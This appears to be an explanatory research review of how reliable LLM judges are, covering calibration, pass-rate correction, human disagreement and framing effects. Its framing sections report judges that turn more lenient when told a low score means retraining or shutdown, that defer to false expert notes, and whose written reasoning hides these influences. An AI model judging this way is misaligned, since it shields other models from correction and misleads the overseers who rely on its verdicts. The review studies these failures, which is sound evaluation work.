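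Averaging scores from different models worked better than using any single model. For most models, averaging several runs of the same model barely reduced the mean absolute error, because this removes random variation but not a judge's constant bias. Averaging GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gave a correlation of 0.91 and an error of 0.85 points. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the error to 0.82, the lowest for any three models. Apollo Research chose these combinations using the same sessions it scored them on, so the gains would probably be smaller on new sessions.

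The best combinations mixed models from different companies, because models from the same company often made the same errors. Errors correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Sonnet 5's and Opus 4.8's rankings of sessions had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, higher than any model's correlation with the reference. A tester without labels who treated this agreement as a sign of accuracy would have overrated both models.

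However, language models also produced the reference labels. Several models scored, reviewed and corrected each label in stages, knowing which failure had been inserted. The researchers adjusted this process until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases. Apollo Research warns that a judge does well in the study by agreeing with this process, which may have biases. If the judges and the process share a bias, the results can't reveal it. Mistakes in the labels would also make the judges' errors look correlated, because every judge is compared with the same wrong label. That could raise all the correlations, but it doesn't easily explain why they were so much higher among Claude and GPT models than among Gemini models.

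### Correcting a pass rate

Labels also let a developer correct a judge's overall pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 90% of accurate summaries (its true positive rate) and 30% of inaccurate ones (its false positive rate). If 500 of 1,000 summaries are accurate, it passes 450 of those and 150 of the others, so its raw pass rate is 60% when the right figure is 50%. In general, if *θ* is the share that deserve a pass, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, the judge's pass rate is

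$$p = \theta t + (1 - \theta) f, \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = \frac{p - f}{t - f}.$$

Here, (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. The formula comes from epidemiology, where researchers use the results of an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. It corrects the total but doesn't show which 150 passes were wrong.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies when this correction fails. The denominator, *t* − *f*, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies errors in the measured pass rate. An error of 3 percentage points becomes 5 points in the corrected rate when *J* is 0.6, and 30 points when *J* is 0.1.

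Comparing two models is riskier, because a developer may measure *t* and *f* on one model's answers and reuse them for the other. Suppose a second model is accurate only 45% of the time but makes more convincing mistakes, so the judge passes 50% of its inaccurate summaries. Its raw pass rate is 68%. With the first model's rates, the corrected figure is (0.68 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 63%. The second model is five points less accurate than the first, but it seems eight points better before the correction and 13 points better after it.

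Fiedler found the same pattern in real data. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
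| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

PPI++ starts from a labelled sample of each model's answers and uses the judge only to adjust that estimate, so a poor judge has little influence. It was the only method in the table that clearly showed Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at three times its real size.

Checking whether *J* is similar for both models is only a partial safeguard. On maths questions, the difference in *J* was small enough to be chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when in fact the models were almost equal. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model, and drawing a weaker conclusion when *J* is low or differs between models.

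### Moving a correction to another task

Correcting individual probabilities raises a similar problem when the task changes. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, code and summaries. In each of 1,176 transfers, the researchers fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another. The judges gave a probability *s* that an answer was correct, and one of the corrections, Platt scaling, replaced it with

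$$g(s) = \sigma\bigl(a \ln\tfrac{s}{1-s} + b\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The number *a* moves probabilities towards or away from 50%, and *b* moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling is a simpler version without *b*. The table shows the 448 main transfers, which used eight open judges with at most 7 billion parameters.

| Correction | Source of the labels | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
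|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | Another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

The paper's summary compares the 34% with the 9%, but those figures come from different methods. With temperature scaling, new labels reduced the share of harmful transfers only from 13% to 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Temperature scaling, the simpler correction, therefore carried over fairly well. One likely reason is that these judges were very poor before correction. Their average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%, so pulling their probabilities towards 50% helped on almost any task.

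Platt scaling fitted on another task seemed to do more harm to better judges. It worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers among four newer open judges. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average Brier score from 0.232 to about 0.284, while Platt scaling with 16 labels from the new task improved it to about 0.180 and did no harm in any transfer. The pattern is suggestive at best, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only leading commercial model in the audit and each task had just 40 items.

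The researchers also tested whether the difference in the share of correct answers between two tasks could serve as a warning sign. It barely predicted whether Platt scaling would help (a correlation of 0.25, and 0.09 with answers from a second model). The paper explains why with an example in which a judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance. On one task both figures are accurate, while on another they are reversed, so the answers given a 25% chance are correct 75% of the time and vice versa. Half the answers are correct on both tasks, but the average calibration error is zero on the first and 50 percentage points on the second. Measuring the difference also requires labels from the new task, and the developer would do better to use those labels to fit a correction.

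### Testing whether a judge can replace human raters

A developer may also want to know whether a judge is good enough to replace the people who would otherwise do the rating. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. The tester sets aside one annotator at a time and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining annotators. The judge beats the annotator if a statistical test supports

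$$\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{human}} - \varepsilon,$$

where *ρ*<sub>judge</sub> is the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person and *ρ*<sub>human</sub> is the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both. The allowance *ε* reflects the lower cost of the judge. In the main experiments it was 0.1 when the humans were crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The judge passes if it beats at least half the annotators.

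Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets and found that accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a model passes. GPT-4o passed on a task about how two words are related, though it matched the majority label on only 38% of items. It failed on the MT-Bench comparisons, even with a larger allowance, though it matched the majority on 68% of them. People agreed with one another only 33% of the time on the first task and 66% on the second. However, the MT-Bench data had just 120 items, and a judge is less likely to pass when there is little data.

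The original test requires the same annotators to label all the items, which large projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and measures how much disagreement rises. The default limit is a 10% increase. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). Counting only each judge's best prompt out of several raised the figure to 47%, but it also gave judges more chances to pass by luck.

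Neither test measures confidence. A judge could match people's labels well enough to pass and still report 99% confidence in every verdict. A developer who wants to accept only the confident verdicts would need to run a separate calibration test with the same labels.

### When labels are costly or people disagree

Critics of this view reply that good labels are often unavailable. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), notes that expert grading often costs too much and that human graders also make mistakes. In several cases, the best model judges it tested were as accurate as people without expert training, at less than a thousandth of the cost. This comparison was a small pilot with three non-experts on each of two benchmarks, and it relied on experts' grades to show that the judges were good enough. A developer who keeps using the same judge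 for the same task can therefore pay for labels just once, and the transfer audit suggests that even 16 labels can help.

Disagreement between people is a harder problem. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed three sets of human ratings in software engineering. In one, six people rated how well each of 400 messages explained why a program was changed, on a scale from 0 to 4. All six agreed on the score for only 21% of the messages, and for half of the 400 the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart.

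Researchers usually combine such ratings into a single label, such as the median. A median is steadier than any one person's rating and so easier to agree with, which can make a judge look better than people. On the disputed messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, their agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead could have been due to chance.

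Choosing disputed items can create the same illusion. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo also seemed to beat the human raters. But when He and colleagues treated one of the raters as the judge and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed, that rater gained a similar lead. Over all items, newer models still scored below people. On the reasons for program changes, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64, compared with 0.78 for a human rater and 0.75 for GPT-4.

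For some questions, more than one rating may be right. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) consider raters who must say whether a comment is toxic when both "yes" and "no" seem reasonable. If people usually choose "no" and a judge model usually chooses "yes", they will appear to disagree even though they interpret the comment in the same way. The researchers suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. In a test with five commercial models, the judge that the usual method selected performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for this ambiguity.

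Calibration against a majority label is also misleading when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people would call a summary's tone neutral, and a judge gives "neutral" a 60% probability. That probability matches opinion exactly, but the majority label is "neutral" for every such summary. The judge therefore appears to be right 100% of the time at 60% confidence, a calibration gap of 40 points.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated this with sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled. A perfect forecaster of the vote shares had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model. They propose comparing the model's probabilities *f<sub>c</sub>* with the shares of people *π<sub>c</sub>* who choose each answer:

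$$\mathrm{DistCE}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |f_c(x) - \pi_c(x)|.$$

If a judge gives "neutral" a probability of 90% when 60% of people agree, its distance from the vote share is 0.30. Temperature scaling cut the trained model's usual calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but it cut the model's average distance from the vote shares only from 0.26 to 0.22.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps the usual calibration error but draws the reference label at random from the annotators' answers. A confidence of 60% then means a 60% chance that a randomly chosen annotator would give the same verdict. With many items, a tester can measure this using only one random annotator per item. But a judge that always reported 60% would look calibrated even if 90% of people agreed with each verdict in one half of the items and 30% with each verdict in the other half. Detecting this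 difference requires several annotators per item, which makes the labels more expensive.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) aims to match judges' probabilities to the distribution of human preferences. This may be difficult, since earlier research discussed in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) found that language models generally struggle to predict how much people will disagree.

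The developer also has to decide whose opinions count. Suppose 90% of one group would pass a summary, but only 10% of another group of the same size would. A judge that outputs 50% is calibrated for the two groups together but wrong by 40 points for each. Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass their test without matching the views of a smaller group. They suggest running the test separately within each group when those views matter.

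## Whether framing that carries no evidence changes the verdict

People who want to correct a judge's confidence and people who think it depends on the prompt first disagree over a simple test. A tester keeps the item, evidence and criteria the same, adds a sentence with no bearing on the right answer, and counts how many verdicts change. If almost none do, a correction fitted under one framing should work under another. If many do, the developer has to choose the framing before measuring anything. It then matters whether a judge's verdicts change less often when it can check the evidence itself.

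### Telling the judge what will happen to the model

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges rate a model more leniently when they know how a bad score will affect it. The study used the same 1,520 responses throughout, drawn from questions in MT-Bench and in HarmBench and WildGuard, which contain harmful requests. The responses were divided equally into four types: safe and helpful, subtly harmful or misleading, refusals, and openly harmful. Three open judges, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, labelled each response SAFE or UNSAFE.

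Each judge saw every response under four system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message). The baseline prompt was only "You are a helpful AI assistant." The others added that models with low scores would undergo retraining, that models with low scores would face permanent shutdown, or that models with high scores would go out to millions of users. That makes 1,520 × 4 × 3 = 18,240 judgments. The main measure is the change in the percentage of UNSAFE verdicts,

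$$\Delta V = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(v_i^{\text{framed}} - v_i^{\text{baseline}}\bigr),$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for UNSAFE and 0 for SAFE. A negative value means that the judge became more lenient.

The largest change on the two safety benchmarks came from DeepSeek-R1. It labelled 33.1% of HarmBench's subtly harmful answers UNSAFE at baseline and 23.3% under the deployment prompt. (One passage in the paper attributes this drop to the shutdown prompt, but that prompt lowered the rate by only 2.3 points.) Average changes were much smaller, between −2.2 and −3.5 points for each combination of judge and prompt. The researchers had expected the deployment prompt to make judges stricter, but all three became more lenient on average.

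To show that the shift toward leniency was not due to chance, Gupta and colleagues divided the safety results into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, benchmark, response type and added prompt. They report leniency in 58 of the 72, which would be very unlikely if each cell were equally likely to shift in either direction. But this count includes cells with no change. In the published tables, 46 cells are more lenient, 10 are unchanged and 16 are stricter, so the lenient and unchanged cells total 56, not 58. Six of the unchanged cells come from Qwen's verdicts on refusals. Qwen labelled none of these refusals UNSAFE at baseline, so its verdicts could not become more lenient.

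The cells are also not independent, because each baseline run is the comparison for three of them. A baseline that happened to be strict would make all three look lenient. Averaging the three changes for each baseline leaves 24 comparisons, of which 17 are more lenient, five are stricter and two show no net change. Chance would produce a split at least this lopsided toward leniency less than 1% of the time, though these comparisons aren't fully independent either, because all three judges saw the same responses. Nearly all of the imbalance comes from HarmBench, which has 30 lenient cells and three stricter ones, while WildGuard has 16 and 13.

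The researchers ran the baseline only once, even though DeepSeek-R1 chose its tokens with some randomness, so the study doesn't measure how often answers flip when the same prompt is repeated. The largest drop was about 15 of 150 answers, and it's unclear how many of those would also have changed in a second baseline run. Paired tests on the largest changes gave low *p*-values, but the researchers chose those changes for testing because they were large.

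Even if the shift is real, the stated consequences might have contributed little to it. The baseline prompt doesn't mention an evaluation, while the other three announce one under the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". No condition added an equally emphatic sentence that didn't mention consequences. Since threats and promises moved verdicts the same way, any such announcement might have had this effect. The prompts also never define SAFE, so the judge has to apply its own standard to borderline answers. Qwen labelled 77% of refusals to MT-Bench's ordinary questions UNSAFE even at baseline, so it may have been using the label for unhelpful answers as well.

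### Showing the judge an earlier score

An earlier score, unlike a stated consequence, suggests a particular verdict to the judge. Some systems have a model revise its work until a judge accepts it, and the score from the previous round can stay in the judge's prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such scores cause anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one.

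Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the mark for acceptance, under three conditions:

- In the baseline condition, the judge saw the task, the text and the rubric.
- In the revision-notice condition, the prompt also identified the text as a revision.
- In the prior-score condition, the prompt contained the notice, the number of the attempt and a previous score. The researchers drew this score at random from the range below 3.99, so it always meant a rejection and had nothing to do with the text's quality.

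The middle condition splits the total effect into two parts:

$$\mu_{\text{score}} - \mu_{\text{baseline}} = (\mu_{\text{notice}} - \mu_{\text{baseline}}) + (\mu_{\text{score}} - \mu_{\text{notice}}).$$

On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 with the notice and 4.36 with the prior score. The notice accounts for 0.20 of the 0.64 drop, and everything added after it accounts for 0.44. The prior-score prompt also included the attempt number, so the 0.44 isn't purely the effect of the prior score. Separating the two effects would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number.

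The researchers chose that text because it showed a strong effect. The next table gives the total effect across all 20 texts.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
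| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

The 95% interval for the change in score excludes zero for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it runs from −1.14 to −0.25. Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. The researchers made 100 calls for each text and condition at each of four temperature settings, or 192,000 in all, so random variation is not a serious worry. The small number of texts is a bigger limitation.

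It is unclear whether the value of the earlier score matters. On the creative-writing text, earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 lowered the probability that GPT-4.1's score would begin with a 5 by about the same amount, from 0.926 to almost zero. But on a summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used messages from a company's compliance system, which people had sorted into three categories. GPT-4.1 reassessed 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them at baseline, 23.0% with a revision notice and 11.3% when the prompt also included the wrong label. Here the notice alone did no harm, and the whole loss came from adding the label. When the prompt gave a wrong label for another 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

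Warning the judge to disregard earlier scores and labels gave mixed results. With the warning, GPT-4.1 judged 74.4% of these 219 messages correctly, whether or not the prompt included the wrong label. But on the summary, the drop in score was about as large with the warning (0.46) as without it (0.43), and asking for step-by-step analysis increased it to 0.63. Removing the earlier score from the prompt avoids the problem.

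### Giving a judge with tools a false review

The judges in these two experiments could only read. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could check the facts themselves. Each judge received the full record of an AI agent's work on a task and tools to run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web. The tasks came from five datasets with automatic checks of whether the agent had succeeded, so the reference labels didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

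Each judge assessed each item three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed the item three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note therefore gave the correct verdict only on items the judge had originally got wrong.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note |
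|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |

Brown and colleagues summarize their results by saying that the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. The rate for a single judge and dataset ranged from 3% (Sonnet on SWE-bench) to 77% (Qwen on database tasks, 36 of 47 verdicts). Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and had the most correct verdicts overturned with it.

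All four judges changed their verdicts more often after a true note than after a false one. Evidence therefore seems to offer some protection against false notes, though wrong verdicts may also be less stable to begin with.

The researchers did not run the judges a second time without the note, so some of the changes may be random variation. They also tested a much weaker note, in which someone who had "only skimmed" the work thought the agent might have got it wrong. It overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the expert's note in the matched test. Even if all of that 8% were random, the expert's note would still account for about 18 percentage points.

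False notes of failure overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false notes of success on four of the five datasets. On web research tasks, they overturned 53%, compared with 14% for false notes of success. The exception was SWE-bench, where false notes of success overturned more (36% against 21%).

A separate experiment with Sonnet 4.6 tested which features of a note matter. The judge read failed attempts and marked which of seven or nine types of error each one contained, with and without a note about those errors. The score was the percentage of error types left unmarked without the note that the judge marked when given it. A score of 100% would mean that the judge accepted the note completely.

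| What the researchers varied | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The errors are present: 65% | The judge should check for them: 22% |
| Source | A domain expert: 80% | An earlier language-model judge: 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely": 62% | "Possibly": 22% |

Without any named source, the figure was still 62%. The researchers also tried a note that named a source but asserted nothing. They report that it had about the same effect as a placebo, a note of equal length with no relevant content, but give no figure for either. The stated-consequences experiment lacks this kind of control. The result suggests that the judge responds to the claim rather than the extra text. However, nobody had established which errors the attempts contained, so some of the newly marked error types may have been present.

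Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful changes into three types by comparing each judge's work with and without the note. In over-trust, the judge finds the same evidence and reaches the right conclusion, but follows the note anyway. In hallucination, it invents a fact or a requirement to justify the new verdict. In under-investigation, it stops checking at the first sign that the note is right. Over-trust accounted for 67% to 75% of harmful changes by the two Claude judges, while the open models' errors were spread more widely across the types.

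Because three language models did this sorting, three people checked 97 of the changes. By majority, they classed 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination. The models agreed with them on 74% but classed 26 changes as hallucination, compared with the people's nine. The models therefore probably overcounted hallucinated evidence, but over-trust is still the main problem.

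Telling these judges to examine cases more thoroughly may not help. The two Claude judges changed their verdicts in response to the framing slightly more often in runs where they took more steps, although this may only mean that unclear cases need more steps. The researchers tested four other safeguards on Sonnet 4.6.

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
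| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction not to defer to a stated verdict | 5% | 12% |
| Short guide based on the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
| Evidence required for every criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second check of each FAIL verdict | 16% | 29% |

The simplest safeguard, a one-line instruction, prevents most of the harm that notes do but also more than half of the corrections they prompt. If a judge is right on 75 of 100 items without notes, and notes then contradict every verdict, it gets about 69 right with no safeguard and about 74 with the instruction, so the instruction helps. If the notes come from a reviewer who is usually right, the lost corrections could outnumber the errors the instruction prevents. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other framings.

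### How the three experiments compare

| Framing | Effect | Control for random variation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences for the model | 2 to 4 points fewer UNSAFE verdicts on average | None | Not recorded |
| Earlier score | 0.01 to 0.71 points lower on a five-point scale | 100 calls per prompt and temperature | Token probabilities for four judges on selected texts |
| Expert's note | 11% to 38% of correct verdicts overturned | Majority of three runs, but no second set without the note | Stated by judges in published examples, but not analysed |

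These effects are not directly comparable, because the first is a net change, in which stricter and more lenient verdicts cancel out, while the last counts only changes from right to wrong. But the differences are large enough to suggest that the more directly a framing gives the judge the answer, the more it changes the verdict. The comparison of asserted errors, requested checks and placebo text also suggests this within a single judge. None of the three experiments tests a judge's leniency towards its own work, which can arise without any added sentence.

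If the pattern holds, text that suggests no answer should have little effect on the verdict. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that completely irrelevant information hardly changed the F1 scores of most safety judges. Individual verdicts may have flipped in ways that cancelled out, but the result suggests that removing earlier verdicts and opinions from the prompt deals with the most harmful kind of framing. Small changes in wording can still affect quality ratings.

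### Whether the judge's reasoning reveals the influence

Gupta and colleagues searched the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before its verdicts for words connected with the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that someone reading the reasoning could not detect the framing's influence.

The search can't support that conclusion. It covered a short list of words and phrases, including "retrain", "shut down", "production" and "my verdict will", so it would have missed a sentence such as "This is a safety audit, so I should be fair to the model." The search also may not have worked as intended, because it found no matches even for "consequence", a word that a model could hardly avoid in thousands of discussions of harmful answers. The published result tables also cover only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments.

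*CRoS* (2026), a study of models answering questions, uses a stricter test. The researchers add a hint towards a wrong answer and count only the questions on which the model switches from the right answer to the hinted one. Another language model then reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint's influence. The same test applied to judges would catch paraphrased acknowledgements and exclude verdicts that the framing did not affect.

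In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) examined the short reasons that six older judges gave for choosing between two texts. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, such as a date or the author's level of education, then swapped them. Swapping the dates 1950 and 2025 on pairs of stories changed the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story by 71 percentage points, yet its reasons never mentioned the dates. On factual questions, though, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%.

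A judge mentioning a label in its reasons doesn't prove that the label influenced its verdict. Qwen3-235B referred to labels for the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, but swapping those labels changed its choices by only three points. An earlier study, *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, but didn't mention other biases.

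The expert's note produced both patterns. In one example, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed all 200 and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it confirmed them again but failed the work with 70% confidence, writing in its reasoning that it deferred to the expert.

In another example, an agent called a museum's erhu a huqin, the name of the family of instruments that includes the erhu. The judge passed the answer as close enough in one run without the note, but failed it as incorrect in a run with the note. Its final explanation discussed only the instrument's name, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect the note. Comparing the two runs gives only weak evidence that the note changed the verdict, because the judge also failed the answer in one of its three runs without the note.

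A developer can also make the judge commit to its evidence before it gives a verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open judges compare summaries that carried false labels about what kind of system wrote them, and then revealed the true labels. After the reveal, judges that had simply chosen a summary changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, compared with 5% to 22% for judges that first had to write notes with quotations and score from those notes alone. Part of this stability may come from ties, since a judge with no preference has less to revise. Most of the study's tests used two versions of the same summary, and with the labels hidden, the note-writing judges called 82% to 94% of such pairs a tie, while the others almost never did. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

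### When a judge should defer

It would be wrong to count every changed verdict as a mistake, because a real expert's opinion is evidence. *BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule as the standard for how far a model should change its mind. For a review that calls the work a failure, the rule is

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{review})}{\Pr(\text{fail} \mid \text{review})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{pass})}{\Pr(\text{fail})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{review} \mid \text{pass})}{\Pr(\text{review} \mid \text{fail})},$$

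where "pass" means that the work deserves a pass.

Suppose a judge is 90% sure that a piece of work should pass, so the odds are 9 to 1. An expert then says it should fail. The expert is right 80% of the time, on good and bad work alike, and makes mistakes that are unrelated to the judge's. The expert's opinion is four times as likely if the work is bad, so the odds fall to 9 to 4 and the judge should still pass the work, with 69% confidence. If the expert is right 95% of the time, the odds fall to 9 to 19 and the judge should fail it. Under these assumptions, the judge should change its verdict only if the expert's accuracy is higher than the judge's own confidence.

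By this standard, the judge in the database example deferred far too much. Going from 99% confidence in a pass to 70% confidence in a fail would be reasonable only if the expert were right about 99.6% of the time. The judge had no information about how accurate the expert was, and it had just counted the records itself. A judge that couldn't query the database would have had a much better reason to defer.

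In practice nobody knows these numbers exactly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore proposes a rule only for clear cases, where a model should reject a plainly false claim and accept a reliable correction. According to the paper, reducing the first kind of error without losing useful corrections is an unsolved problem, and the safeguards tested on Sonnet 4.6 had the same difficulty.

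The framings in these experiments differ in how much a sensible judge should make of them:

- An expert's verdict on the same work is evidence, and its weight depends on the expert's record and on what the judge can check.
- An earlier label for the same item is also evidence, but often weak. The old classifier in the compliance system was right about half the time with three categories. If its errors were spread evenly, its label should have changed GPT-4.1's mind only when GPT-4.1 considered its own choice less than twice as likely as the classifier's.
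- A low score for an earlier draft says little about a revised text that the judge can read in full.
- A date may matter for a factual answer, which could be out of date, but shouldn't decide which of two stories is better.
- What will happen to the model has no bearing on whether its answer is harmful.

The last case has a complication, because a SAFE or UNSAFE verdict combines a probability with a threshold. Someone deciding whether to raise an alarm should do so when

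$$p \times (\text{cost of a missed danger}) > (1 - p) \times (\text{cost of a false alarm}),$$

where *p* is the probability that the answer is harmful. Consequences can reasonably change the two costs, but not *p*. If a wrong UNSAFE could shut a model down, a higher threshold would at least make sense, even though nobody asked the judge to weigh costs. Sending a model to millions of users makes a missed danger worse, so the threshold should fall and the judge should flag more answers. The judges in the stated-consequences experiment flagged fewer. Whether their estimates of harm had changed or only their thresholds can't be determined from verdicts alone, and Gupta and colleagues had no access to the token probabilities that might have separated the two.

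## Whether confident verdicts are the stable ones

A developer who cannot keep every influence out of a prompt can use a confidence threshold to send a judge's doubtful verdicts to a person. This would remove most of the harm from framing if framing changed only the verdicts the judge was unsure about. If framing also changes confident verdicts, the threshold will miss those changes. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether it does.

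### A judge trained to give probabilities

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the more encouraging results. It tested Jev, the TypeSafe model released in September 2026 that returns probabilities instead of text.

TypeSafe aims to train Jev so that answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says the training uses proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, on decisions with checkable outcomes. The architecture, training data and exact reward are secret, as *Typed Decision Models* (2026) notes, so outsiders can describe Jev's behaviour but not explain it. Li and colleagues work at Carnegie Mellon University and declare no connection with TypeSafe. A US government standards institute and a university centre funded their work, and OpenAI,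 which makes several of the rival judges, gave them free use of its models.

They propose a simple rule. If Jev's highest probability is at least 0.9, its verdict stands. Otherwise a stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, assesses the item without seeing Jev's answer, and its verdict replaces Jev's. For pairs of answers, Jev judges both orders, and the program averages the two probabilities that A is better:

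$$\bar{p}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[p(A \mid A \text{ first}) + p(A \mid B \text{ first})\bigr].$$

On 1,610 pairs not used to set the threshold, Jev's verdict was kept 68.5% of the time. Jev and GPT-6 together were right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much.

Averaging over the two orders protects this rule from order effects. If Jev prefers A in one order and B in the other, the average cannot exceed (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, so the pair always goes to GPT-6. Testing whether confident verdicts are stable therefore requires Jev's confidence in a single order.

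### Which of Jev's verdicts changed

Jev changed none of its verdicts in 96 repeated requests and four (8%) in 48 requests with a paraphrased rubric. That is clearly more than the variation in a test cited by the paper, where 4 of 510 labels changed on an identical repeat. *Typed Decision Models* doesn't report Jev's confidence in the four verdicts that changed with the paraphrased rubric, so the test closest to the earlier rewording experiments doesn't show whether a confidence threshold would have caught them.

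Answer order gives much better evidence. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 95 of 1,850 verdicts. When Jev's confidence in the first order was below 0.6, 46% of verdicts changed. That rate fell to 22%, 10% and 1.5% in the next three confidence bands, and only 3 of the 1,293 verdicts at 0.9 or above changed.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. With two possible answers, a verdict changes only if its probability crosses 0.5. If *q* is the confidence in the first order and *p* and *p′* are the probabilities of the same answer in the two orders, a flip requires

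$$|p - p'| \ge q - 0.5.$$

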